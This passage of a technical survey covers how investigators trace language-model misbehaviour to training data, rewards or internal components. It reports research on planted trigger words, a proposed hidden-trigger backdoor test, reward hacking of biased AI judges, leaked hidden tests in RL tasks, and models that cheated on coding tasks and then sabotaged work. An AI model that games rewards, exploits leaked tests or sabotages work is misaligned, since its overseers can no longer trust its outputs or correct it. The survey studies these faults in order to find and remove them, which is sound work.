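SwapMagic is the researchers' own method, and MAGIC is the earlier one that differentiates through the whole training run. Here gradient-based methods did clearly better than a judge reading the examples, the opposite of the result for risky financial advice. The bad financial examples were obvious but largely interchangeable. The examples with a hidden trait look harmless, so a judge has little evidence to identify them by, but gradients can still reflect their effect on the model.

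Replacing 1% of the data had a large effect even though the cause is diffuse. Part of the reduction probably comes from what the new examples teach, as with the swapped responses in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*. Random replacement had almost no effect, so the choice of examples clearly mattered too.

Even the best method left about half of the mentions in place. Rosser and colleagues describe their methods as slow and expensive, and the test as unrealistically favorable. They knew which behavior to measure and had a clean version of every response, while someone investigating a deployed model may have neither advantage.

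### Forecasting misalignment before training

If a problem is visible in a dataset as a whole, a developer might catch it before training. To test this, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 misbehaviors. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase a particular misbehavior, such as deception or flattery. The researchers determined the correct answers by fine-tuning the models and then testing them on multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each.

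Language models were poor forecasters when asked directly. A forecaster's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random case where the misbehavior increased than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.48 to 0.65, and models asked to predict their own behavior scored 0.448.

The researchers' own system scored 0.801 on models and datasets that it had not seen before. It combines four numbers using logistic regression:

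- how often the misbehavior had increased in earlier training runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes toward that misbehavior, according to a language model that inspects it
- the highest such score for any of the 16 misbehaviors, as a measure of how broadly the data might corrupt the model
- how often the target model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning

The forecast depends mainly on the third number, and so on whether the data looks bad to a reader. This fits the idea that emergent misalignment involves a general change of character. Many of the benchmark's datasets contain deliberate misbehavior, so the forecast may not score as well on data where the cause is as hard to see as context confusion or subliminal learning.

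The improvement over a simple guess is also smaller than a reader might expect from the 0.801 score. The misbehavior increased in about 22% of the test cases. Always predicting a 22% chance of an increase would give an average squared error of 0.172, compared with 0.134 for the researchers' system.

Forecasting a dataset's effect is easier than finding the examples responsible for it. Chen and colleagues used their system to help a classifier remove examples from UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment for all four models tested, though an ordinary classifier tied with it on one model. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment scores rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and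 by 0.13 after training on the full dataset, a difference within the margin of error. The forecasts are therefore more useful for choosing which datasets to examine than which examples to delete.

### When there is no small cause to find

Deleting examples can prevent a behavior only if the remaining data doesn't also produce it. An investigator can check this before ranking any examples, by training on a part of the data that contains no plausible suspects, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems. If the behavior still appears, deleting the suspects will probably fail, however good the ranking. Training on a random sample is less informative, because a random tenth of the data still contains about a tenth of the suspects, which may be enough to produce the behavior.

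The clearest successes on natural data involve refusal. Removing suspect examples restored refusals in OLMo 2 and reduced them in Rosser and Lee's version of Olmo 3. In both cases, some training examples openly showed a model refusing or complying, and the rest evidently didn't teach the same behavior. These conditions favor attribution, and it is too early to expect similar success with deception or flattery, which may appear in milder forms throughout the data.

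Behaviors caused by a small set of training examples may also become rarer as datasets grow. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes research on image generators in which the connection between an image and particular training examples weakened as training data increased. The researchers concluded that when models are trained on large datasets, there is often no such connection to find, even with perfect tools. Language models may differ, since a few hundred examples in a short fine-tuning run can still change their behavior. But when many different parts of the data could each produce the behavior on their own, a ranked list of examples can't identify the root cause. The useful thing to change is then the whole dataset, the teacher model that generated it, or an earlier training stage.

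## Tracing behavior learned by reinforcement learning

Retraining without suspect examples is a fair test only if the rest of the training data stays the same. In RL it doesn't, because each round of training changes the model, and the model generates the responses it learns from in the next round. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this a circular dependency between data and model in *A Snapshot of Influence*. The effect of a response also depends on how it scored compared with other responses to the same prompt.

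### Rewards relative to a group

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to research on the model DeepSeekMath. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and GRPO converts their rewards into advantages, using a formula that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

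Here $r_i$ is the reward for response i, and G is the number of responses in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. These are the advantages for some groups of four:

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
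| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In a group of four responses, one with a reward of 1 has an advantage of 1.73 if it is the only good one, 0.58 if two others are equally good, and 0 if all four are. An investigator therefore can't tell from a response's text and reward alone what it taught the model.

### What removing a rollout means

Removing a rollout changes the model's weights, and the changed model then generates different rollouts. A true retraining test has to train on these new rollouts. It would be simpler to save all the rollouts from the original run, delete the suspected ones and repeat the same updates on the rest.

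Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, found that such a replay can fail even if nobody deletes anything. They repeated the RL updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its saved rollouts. The replayed model's accuracy on math problems rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. With a standard correction for the mismatch between the model being trained and the one that generated the rollouts, the replay worked until about step 600, after which accuracy dropped sharply.

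Subtracting the average reward is the likely reason. When a model learns from its own responses, this subtraction doesn't change the average update. But once small numerical differences make the replayed model diverge from the original, the subtraction pushes it further away. An investigator who deleted suspect training data and replayed the rest might therefore see a misbehavior disappear only because the model had collapsed.

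Ordinary SFT on the saved rollouts worked much better. With one update per batch, in the original order and without rewards, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original run on average. Training repeatedly on only the last of 1,000 batches nearly matched the final model. On a set of logic puzzles, this reduced the gap from 71.9 points to 0.9.

Late rollouts can therefore be enough to teach a behavior, although the model produces them only because of earlier training. An investigator must decide whether "the rollouts responsible" means those that started the behavior or those that best demonstrate it. Sheng and colleagues studied reasoning ability, so their finding may not hold for every misbehavior.

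### A planted trigger word

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution methods can find rollouts known to be responsible for a behavior. The test, BehaviorTrace, trains the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer with the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contains another made-up word, "frobnitz".

Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on ten examples of this behavior, then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses were eligible for a bonus reward of 8, which they earned if they contained QZXBT. The responses that earned the bonus are the planted cause. In three runs that differed only in their random seed, the final models produced QZXBT for 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 new prompts.

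To check that the bonus rollouts mattered, Nautiyal removed them and retrained. The share of answers containing QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, changed nothing on any seed.

This is good evidence of a cause, but it has limits. With 20 prompts, the drops amount to seven, three and six answers, so the smallest could be partly chance. On the first seed, the model still said QZXBT about 65% of the time, so RL had only strengthened a habit that came from SFT. The retraining also used an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus applied throughout training, so it supports the claim that such a bonus teaches the behavior but doesn't directly test the early rollouts in the main experiment.

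Nautiyal then had several attribution methods rank all the rollouts, including versions of TracIn and TRAK. The table shows precision, meaning the share of the top-ranked rollouts that had earned the bonus. Each list was as long as the number of bonus rollouts:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the behavior's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
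| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Guessing among all rollouts | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Guessing among rollouts from the early steps | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

When Nautiyal compared the methods on only the early steps, where the cause was, they were all within about 0.03 of chance. Across all steps, their precision was more than four times that of guessing, but ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, did about as well. Guessing among the early steps would have beaten every method.

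### Why the scores mislead

Gradient size did well because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose all four responses to a prompt contain QZXBT and are otherwise equally good. Each has a 50% chance of qualifying for the bonus, so the rewards differ in seven groups out of eight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives those groups a substantial update however small the bonus is. After step 200 there is no bonus, so a group like this has equal rewards and produces no update. Large gradients therefore indicate when the bonus was active, but not which behavior it rewarded.

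The rankings also used one gradient for each training step, so all rollouts in a step received the same score and no method could separate them. Most early steps contained both bonus and ordinary rollouts, so even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached a precision of only 0.55 to 0.58.

Nautiyal therefore calculated a separate gradient for each response. The logs did not include the original text, so this test used new responses generated by the checkpoint at step 100. It measured how often a method ranked a response containing QZXBT above one from the same group that did not contain it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

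The confounder here was fluency, meaning how probable a response is under the model. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. On seed 2, ranking responses by fluency, measured as average log-probability per token, scored 0.724, compared with 0.669 for the gradient method. Fluency did at least as well as every gradient method on all three seeds.

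Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. What remained depended on the seed:

| Ranking, adjusted for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

A researcher who had run only one seed would have concluded from seed 1 that direction works and size doesn't, or the opposite from seed 0. On a second batch of responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing. The confidence interval for a single batch doesn't include this variation between batches.

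### A signal in individual tokens

Gradient methods also need a target that represents the behavior. Nautiyal built one target by placing QZXBT at the start of an answer, and another from places where the model had actually used the word. A word's gradient depends on the text before it, so these targets can point in different directions. The table gives the cosine similarity between each target and the gradient of the trigger word alone:

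| Target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QZXBT in the model's own responses | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| QZXBT at the start of an answer | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

The target from real responses matched on every seed, which was the only consistent positive result. The gradient for a whole response averages over all its tokens, so one distinctive word in a 200-token response contributes little. Scoring individual tokens or passages may therefore work better than scoring entire rollouts.

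It is only a lead, though, because a text search for QZXBT would find the same tokens without any gradients, and Nautiyal notes that simple rules nearly reproduce the list of bonus rollouts. A behavior such as flattery may be hard to find by text search because no single word identifies it, but no single token's gradient could represent it either.

Nautiyal proposes a checklist for evaluating attribution in RL:

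- Compare each method with a ranking by gradient size alone.
- Check how far even a perfect method could exceed chance before deciding what counts as success.
- Make sure the stored gradients cover the weights involved in the behavior. (An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536 values, which left out the trigger word.)
- Build the target from the behavior in its real context.
- Compare each method with a ranking by fluency, and control for fluency.
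- Repeat the test with several seeds and several batches of responses.

These checks are useful well beyond this experiment, but the negative result may not generalize. BehaviorTrace is one researcher's study of one small model and one artificial behavior that SFT had already introduced. Nautiyal tested only one attribution method on individual responses, at one checkpoint. The problem with gradient size may also differ in RL algorithms that don't divide by a group's standard deviation.

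### Attribution within and across rounds

Hu and colleagues avoid the circular dependency by examining one training round at a time. The rollouts are fixed within a round, so a method like TracIn can compare each rollout's gradient with the gradient of a target, such as the probability of a certain action. They use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that scores actions against a learned prediction of future reward instead of a group average.

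In a simple navigation game, the most harmful records tended to be those where the estimate of how good a move was was badly wrong, so training encouraged a poor move or discouraged a good one. Across several games and simulations, removing harmful records in each round let models match the performance of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. The method also sped up training a language model to be less toxic.

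Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't have a clear counterfactual meaning. The scores also can't be used to trace behavior to earlier rounds. In BehaviorTrace, a ranking based on recent rollouts had zero precision because the bonus had ended hundreds of steps before.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow a record's effect through later rounds. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they found that some records which looked harmful at first helped in the long run. They estimate how removing a record shifts the weights, and update this shift, Δ, after each training step:

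$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = A_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(0)}$$

Here t is the round and j is the update within it. The matrix A describes how the update carries the existing shift forward. B describes the effect of the different rollouts the altered model would generate, which depends on the shift at the start of the round.

They checked the estimates by retraining two simulated robots with new rollouts. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. This is an improvement, but it is far below the 0.97 that MAGIC reached on a supervised fine-tuning run. Leaving out B made almost no difference, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the altered rollouts had little time to have an effect. Liu and colleagues did not determine when that effect would become large.

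Much of this research aims to improve training rather than explain behavior. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) keeps only rollouts whose gradients agree with those of solutions that people prefer. On grade-school math, this raised exact-match accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points over PPO for five models. Gradient agreement is evidently informative, but filtering by it can improve a model without identifying what caused any particular behavior.

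In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare each rollout's gradient with the batch average, without using preferred solutions. They point out that a rollout with a large gradient can pass this filter because its own gradient is part of the average. Suppose three rollouts have the gradient (1, 0) and a fourth has (−1, 5). The average is (0.5, 1.25), and the fourth gradient's dot product with it is −0.5 + 6.25 = 5.75, so the fourth rollout is kept even though it opposes the others. Its dot product with the average of the other three is −1. The method also assumes that most rollouts in a batch are beneficial. If most of them exploit the same flaw in the reward, the filter would keep those and might discard the rest.

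### Auditing the reward

An investigator can instead examine what the reward favors, as OpenAI did when it compared responses to the same task with and without goblins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains when a reward makes a behavior more common. It considers training that maximizes reward while penalizing changes from the original model. In the ideal solution, each response's original probability is proportional to its new probability divided by $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training pursues it. The frequency of a behavior g therefore changes by

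$$E_{\text{new}}[g] - E_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{E_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are flattering, and $e^{\beta r}$ averages 2 for these and 1 for the rest. Training then raises flattery to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. An investigator can estimate this before training by sampling responses from the original model and scoring them. Average rewards can mislead, because the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards. With β = 1, rewards split evenly between 0 and 4 average 2, but their $e^{\beta r}$ averages 27.8, compared with 12.2 for a constant reward of 2.5.

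Test results also depend on which responses are scored. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested four outside reward models on pairs of responses with and without the word "AI", and they tended to give higher scores to the responses without it. But when the same models scored responses sampled for selection, those with "AI" received higher rewards on average. A reward that doesn't directly favor a habit can still reinforce it if the habit tends to appear in responses that are better in other ways. Replacing the word "goblin" in a response and rescoring it could therefore miss a reward that makes goblins more common.

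A biased reward doesn't always produce the corresponding behavior. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence in high-quality reward models, so an audit may find more possible causes of a behavior than actual ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in an AI judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. The model being trained learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments. The researchers suspect that in the other two it produced the favored behavior too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

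Rollouts can show which biases a model learned. In the same study, an AI agent read the responses and scores from different points in training, without knowing which bias was planted. It looked for a habit that had become more common and narrowed down when it began. The best version detected the change in all six runs and dated it to within 20 steps on average. This method doesn't require gradients or a list of responsible rollouts.

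Reading rollouts can also reveal a fault in the task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits during an RL run that led to 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks. One coding task revealed the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct solution in the project's version history. Fixing such a leak removes the incentive to exploit it, whereas the model could keep exploiting it if only the offending rollouts were deleted. There are also far fewer rewards and tasks to inspect than rollouts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100 million rollouts in four weeks of training.

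When the reward directly favors the misbehavior, the reward is therefore a better place to look for the root cause than individual rollouts. It is less clear where to look when the behavior generalizes from something else. *Avalon-M1* cites research in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage work. An audit that checked whether the reward favored sabotage could miss the connection, because the reward might have favored only the cheating. Nautiyal expects attribution to be most worthwhile when the cause doesn't resemble the behavior, but BehaviorTrace, which uses a single trigger word, doesn't test such a case.

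## Accuracy, confounding and cost compared

An investigator with a misbehaving model and a limited budget has to decide which method to try first. The four main families are spectrum-based ranking, delta debugging, training-data attribution (TDA) and activation patching. They need different materials, and they answer different questions about cause:

| | Spectrum-based ranking | Delta debugging | TDA | Activation patching |
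|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing and passing cases | Many of both | One failing case, sometimes also a passing one | Examples of the behavior | Matched pairs |
| Model weights | For neurons, but not for agent logs | Not for prompts | For most methods | Yes |
| Training data | No | Only to search the data | Yes | No |
| Retraining | No | For every test, if searching the data | To check the ranking | No |
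| What it returns | A ranked list of parts | A 1-minimal set, or a small difference between two cases | A ranked list of training examples | The effect of each component on the output |
| Question it answers | Which parts are active when the model fails? (This is only a correlation.) | Which pieces does this failure need, given the others? | How would the model behave if it had trained without this example? | Does the output depend on this activation? |
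| Main confounder | Symptoms and topics that accompany failure | Random test results | Shared wording and gradient size | Unnatural activations and dormant pathways |
| Cost for n suspects | The same number of runs for any n | From about 2 log₂ n to n² + 3n tests | One gradient per example | One run per component |

If the number of candidate causes doubles, a suspiciousness ranking needs no extra runs, because each run records all of them. Training data attribution needs twice as many gradients, and activation patching needs twice as many runs. Delta debugging needs two more tests in the best case and about four times as many in the worst case.

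Attribution patching avoids most of this growth by estimating every effect from a few runs, but its reliability depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with exact patching in two robot-control models. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects correlated at 0.95. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that directional changes to the instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but exact patching found a negative effect.

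All four families of methods can mislead when either of two causes is enough to produce a behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a component may still matter if patching it fails, and that there may be other causes even if patching it succeeds.

### Why the success rates are not comparable

Most published results are percentages, but they measure different things and shouldn't be used to rank the methods. Ochiai ranked a faulty statement in the top five for 31% of real Java faults. EK-FAC picked out 71% of the planted financial advice. Restoring one activation in GPT-2 XL repaired 47% of the damage done by noise, and removing flagged pairs from OLMo 2's DPO data reduced harmful responses by 63%.

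Five random statements from a large program would almost never include the faulty one, so 31% is far better than guessing. Random deletion caught 50% of the financial advice, so 71% is a modest improvement. The 47% measures the size of an effect rather than a success rate, so an experiment would produce a figure near zero if it correctly found that no single activation mattered. The 63% depends on how much data the researchers removed as well as on the ranking, and even a perfect ranking would score badly if the cause were spread across much of the data.

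A method can also find a planted example that had no effect on the model, so high recall on planted data doesn't show that the method detects training effects. In *STRIDE* (2026), Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on web text that included copies of benchmark math problems, then tested whether attribution methods could find the copy of each problem. AirRep, which compares learned representations of texts, found 90% of the copies of problems that the model had memorized and 94% of those it hadn't. It was matching identical text, regardless of what the model had learned from it.

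Scores on the same metric can differ between studies too. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) measured how well four methods predicted the behavior of 400 retrained GPT-2 models. The rank correlation (LDS) was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. SOURCE approximates MAGIC's calculation using a few checkpoints, and TrackStar compresses gradients so that it can handle very large datasets. But *LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) reports 0.39 for EK-FAC, also on GPT-2 and text from Wikipedia. That study trained five models on each random half of the data and averaged their results. Averaging removes some random variation that no method could predict, which may explain part of the difference.

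The best comparison would test all four families on the same planted cause, but no published study seems to have done this. For ordinary software, Zou and colleagues compared seven families of techniques on the same 357 faults. *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) combines two of the families, which fit together well because delta debugging produces passing and failing variants of an input and spectrum-based localization requires both. For language models, the closest comparison is Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice, but all of its methods score training data.

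A hidden trigger would make a good test case. Experimenters could fine-tune a model on a few hundred examples that teach it to give harmful advice whenever a certain phrase appears. Delta debugging should find the phrase, TDA should find the examples, and patching or a suspiciousness ranking should find the components that respond to the phrase. Because the methods find different things, a fair comparison would measure how much computation each one needs before someone can use its result to remove the behavior.

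### The largest models and datasets

An investigator who wants to study many behaviors would ideally compute each training example's gradient once and keep it, but storage is the main obstacle. One gradient for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model takes up 62.4 gigabytes, so a million would take up 62 petabytes. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, reduce each gradient to about 2,000 numbers per weight matrix and keep little more than the sign of each number. Each example then takes up about 116 kilobytes, and a million take up 116 gigabytes. Processing one example took 0.247 seconds on a single Nvidia B200 chip, so a million would take just under three days.

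Li, Le and colleagues applied their own compression method to Apertus-70B and 3.8 million SFT examples. Once they had stored the gradients, scoring every example for 1,000 queries took 4 to 14 minutes. They used only the first 512 tokens of each example, so a cause later in a long response would not have affected the scores.

The largest dataset is in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which introduced TrackStar and applied it to more than 160 billion pretraining tokens. These are some of the largest or best-documented runs:

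| Study | Model parameters | Data scored | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | A fraction of the pretraining data | – |
| *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* | 8 billion | Over 160 billion pretraining tokens | – |
| Li, Le and colleagues | 70 billion | 3.8 million SFT examples | 186–200 hours on two H200 chips |
| Li, Le and colleagues | 7 billion | 2.2 million SFT examples | 68–72 hours on one H200 chip |
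| Rosser and Lee | 7 billion | 25,000 SFT examples | About 2 hours on eight H200 chips |

Even 160 billion tokens is less than 3% of the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining. The 2.2 million examples in the fourth row contained at most 2.3 billion tokens, because the researchers cut each example to 1,024 tokens. At the speed of that run, processing 5.9 trillion tokens would take at least 178,000 hours on one H200 chip, or about a week on 1,024 chips. A large developer could afford this for an important investigation, but few others could.

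At these scales, the evidence for accuracy is weak. TrackStar, which handled the most data, scored lowest in Quirke and colleagues' tests. Retraining models with billions of parameters was impractical for Heo and colleagues, so they measured how closely their rankings matched EK-FAC's. This is a reasonable substitute because on GPT-2 the rankings that matched EK-FAC best also tended to best predict the results of retraining. But EK-FAC predicts those results poorly, and a ranking that matched it perfectly would have the same errors.

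Dagli and colleagues checked their scores against subsets of the pretraining data, for models of up to 1.38 billion parameters. Their method took 9.9 hours on one H100 chip for the largest model and had the best linear datamodeling score (LDS), but this was only 0.17. Most of these methods also assume that the effects of separate examples add up. Sindlinger and colleagues found that interactions between examples mattered considerably, even for language patterns and facts chosen because they seemed to depend on specific examples.

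Quirke and colleagues have now applied MAGIC, the more accurate method, to a fairly large fine-tuning run, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity. They used LoRA to save computation. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

Most of the work in using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes before the investigation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training an SAE on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one H100 chip, while evaluating 16 SAEs at many points in their training took between 500 and 650 hours of chip time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes an SAE for Llama 3.1 70B, but the paper normally covers only the middle layer and uses 5 million tokens.

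Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. To produce them, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Developers may have trained SAEs on larger models of their own. For example, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published.

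Attribution graphs need transcoders too. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training them for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Human experts then worked out the final circuits from the graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. Each graph covers only one prompt, so interpreting enough of them to explain a broad behavior could take more human time than computer time.

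### Ranking suspects and confirming them

In delta debugging and exact activation patching, every test is an intervention, so the search itself provides evidence of cause. Training data attribution (TDA) and suspiciousness scores only identify possible causes. Confirming them is a separate step, which for training data usually takes more compute than identifying them.

Rosser and Lee needed about 16 hours of chip time to score their 25,000 examples with EK-FAC. Most of that time went into approximating the Hessian, and they could reuse the approximation for other behaviors. The language-model judge cost more overall, probably because it had to read every example again for each behavior. Retraining took more time and money than either method. Testing seven behaviors with four ranking methods and two deletion sizes requires 56 retrained models, not counting the random controls.

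*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge to training data, reports that retraining checks took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

Li, Le and colleagues avoided this computation for their two larger models by using a tail-patch test. They trained the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured whether the query response became more likely. The test takes little computation, but it shows whether more of the same data would strengthen a behavior, not whether removing the data would weaken it. If the training data contains duplicates, training on one copy again could strengthen the behavior even though deleting that copy would have no effect.

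### How much of a change could be noise

Someone who has paid for a retraining test still has to decide whether the result is more than chance. In Rosser and Lee's test, which used 800 answers per model, random deletion lowered the share of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.187 \times 0.813}{800} + \frac{0.139 \times 0.861}{800}} \approx 0.0184$$

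The fall of 4.8 percentage points is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. If the sampling of answers were the only source of noise, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 100 tests. The 6,000 deleted examples were selected at random, yet an investigator who saw the same fall after deleting 6,000 suspect examples might have concluded that they were the cause. This is why a comparison with the original model isn't enough.

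The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. Suppose that the true rate varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{1.84^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the fall is only 1.4 standard errors. Sampling more answers would help little, because even with unlimited answers the standard error would be 2.8 points. With five training runs per condition it would be 1.5 points, and the same fall would be 3.2 standard errors.

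Real variation can be much larger than 2 points, as it was in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*.

### What outsiders cannot do

People who can only chat with a model can shrink prompts, compare failing and passing agent runs, and compare published versions of the model. If the developer releases the weights, outsiders can also rank neurons, train SAEs and patch activations. These methods can show what in the model produces a behavior, but not which training data led to it.

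Influence functions need the finished model and its training data. MAGIC and SOURCE also need checkpoints from during training. Quirke and colleagues note that the developers of Llama and Qwen release only the final versions, so outsiders can use these two methods only on their own fine-tuning runs. A substitute dataset, like the one Vetter and colleagues used, can suggest what kind of text was responsible, but it can't show that the model was trained on that text.

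Outsiders can't run a retraining test without the original data, or find the stage at which a behavior appeared without checkpoints. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can train GPT-5.4 again without the Nerdy reward, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the goblins. Open models such as Olmo 3 and Apertus remove this barrier, but retraining them is still expensive. Li, Le and colleagues had the public data for both but lacked the resources to train either model.

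### A procedure that combines the families

A sensible investigation starts with tests that take little computation and can rule out many suspects, and retrains only when few remain:

1. **Measure the behavior and check the prompt.** Choose the questions and the judge in advance, and sample enough answers to know the rate. Then shrink several failing prompts with delta debugging, repeating each test. If the behavior depends on one instruction, changing that instruction may be enough.
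2. **Narrow the stage.** Run the same evaluation on every checkpoint. If another training pipeline doesn't produce the behavior, train hybrids of the two. If the behavior appears during RL, inspect the rewards and tasks before the rollouts, whose scores have confounders of their own.
3. **Rank suspects within that stage.** Compare good and bad answers to the same prompts to find internal features associated with the behavior. Score the training examples with at least two methods that use different information, such as a judge and gradients. Score them for an unrelated response too, and distrust examples that rank high for both.
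4. **Intervene in the trained model.** Patch or suppress the features that guided the ranking and see whether the behavior changes. If it doesn't, they were probably a poor guide to the data, and it is better to learn this before paying for retraining.
5. **Retrain against a random control.** Train on the full data, on the data without the suspects, and on the data without a random set of the same size. Five runs of each make 15 in total. Measure other behaviors as well, in case the training simply failed.

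Xiao and Aranguri followed much of this sequence when they investigated OLMo 2. Their success shows that it can work on a natural misbehavior, although refusal is easier to trace than most misbehaviors.

If removing the suspect examples reduces the behavior no more than random deletion does, training on data with no plausible suspects helps to show whether the ranking was wrong or the remaining data is enough to teach the behavior. If the remaining data is enough, the next experiment should replace the responses or the model that generated them.
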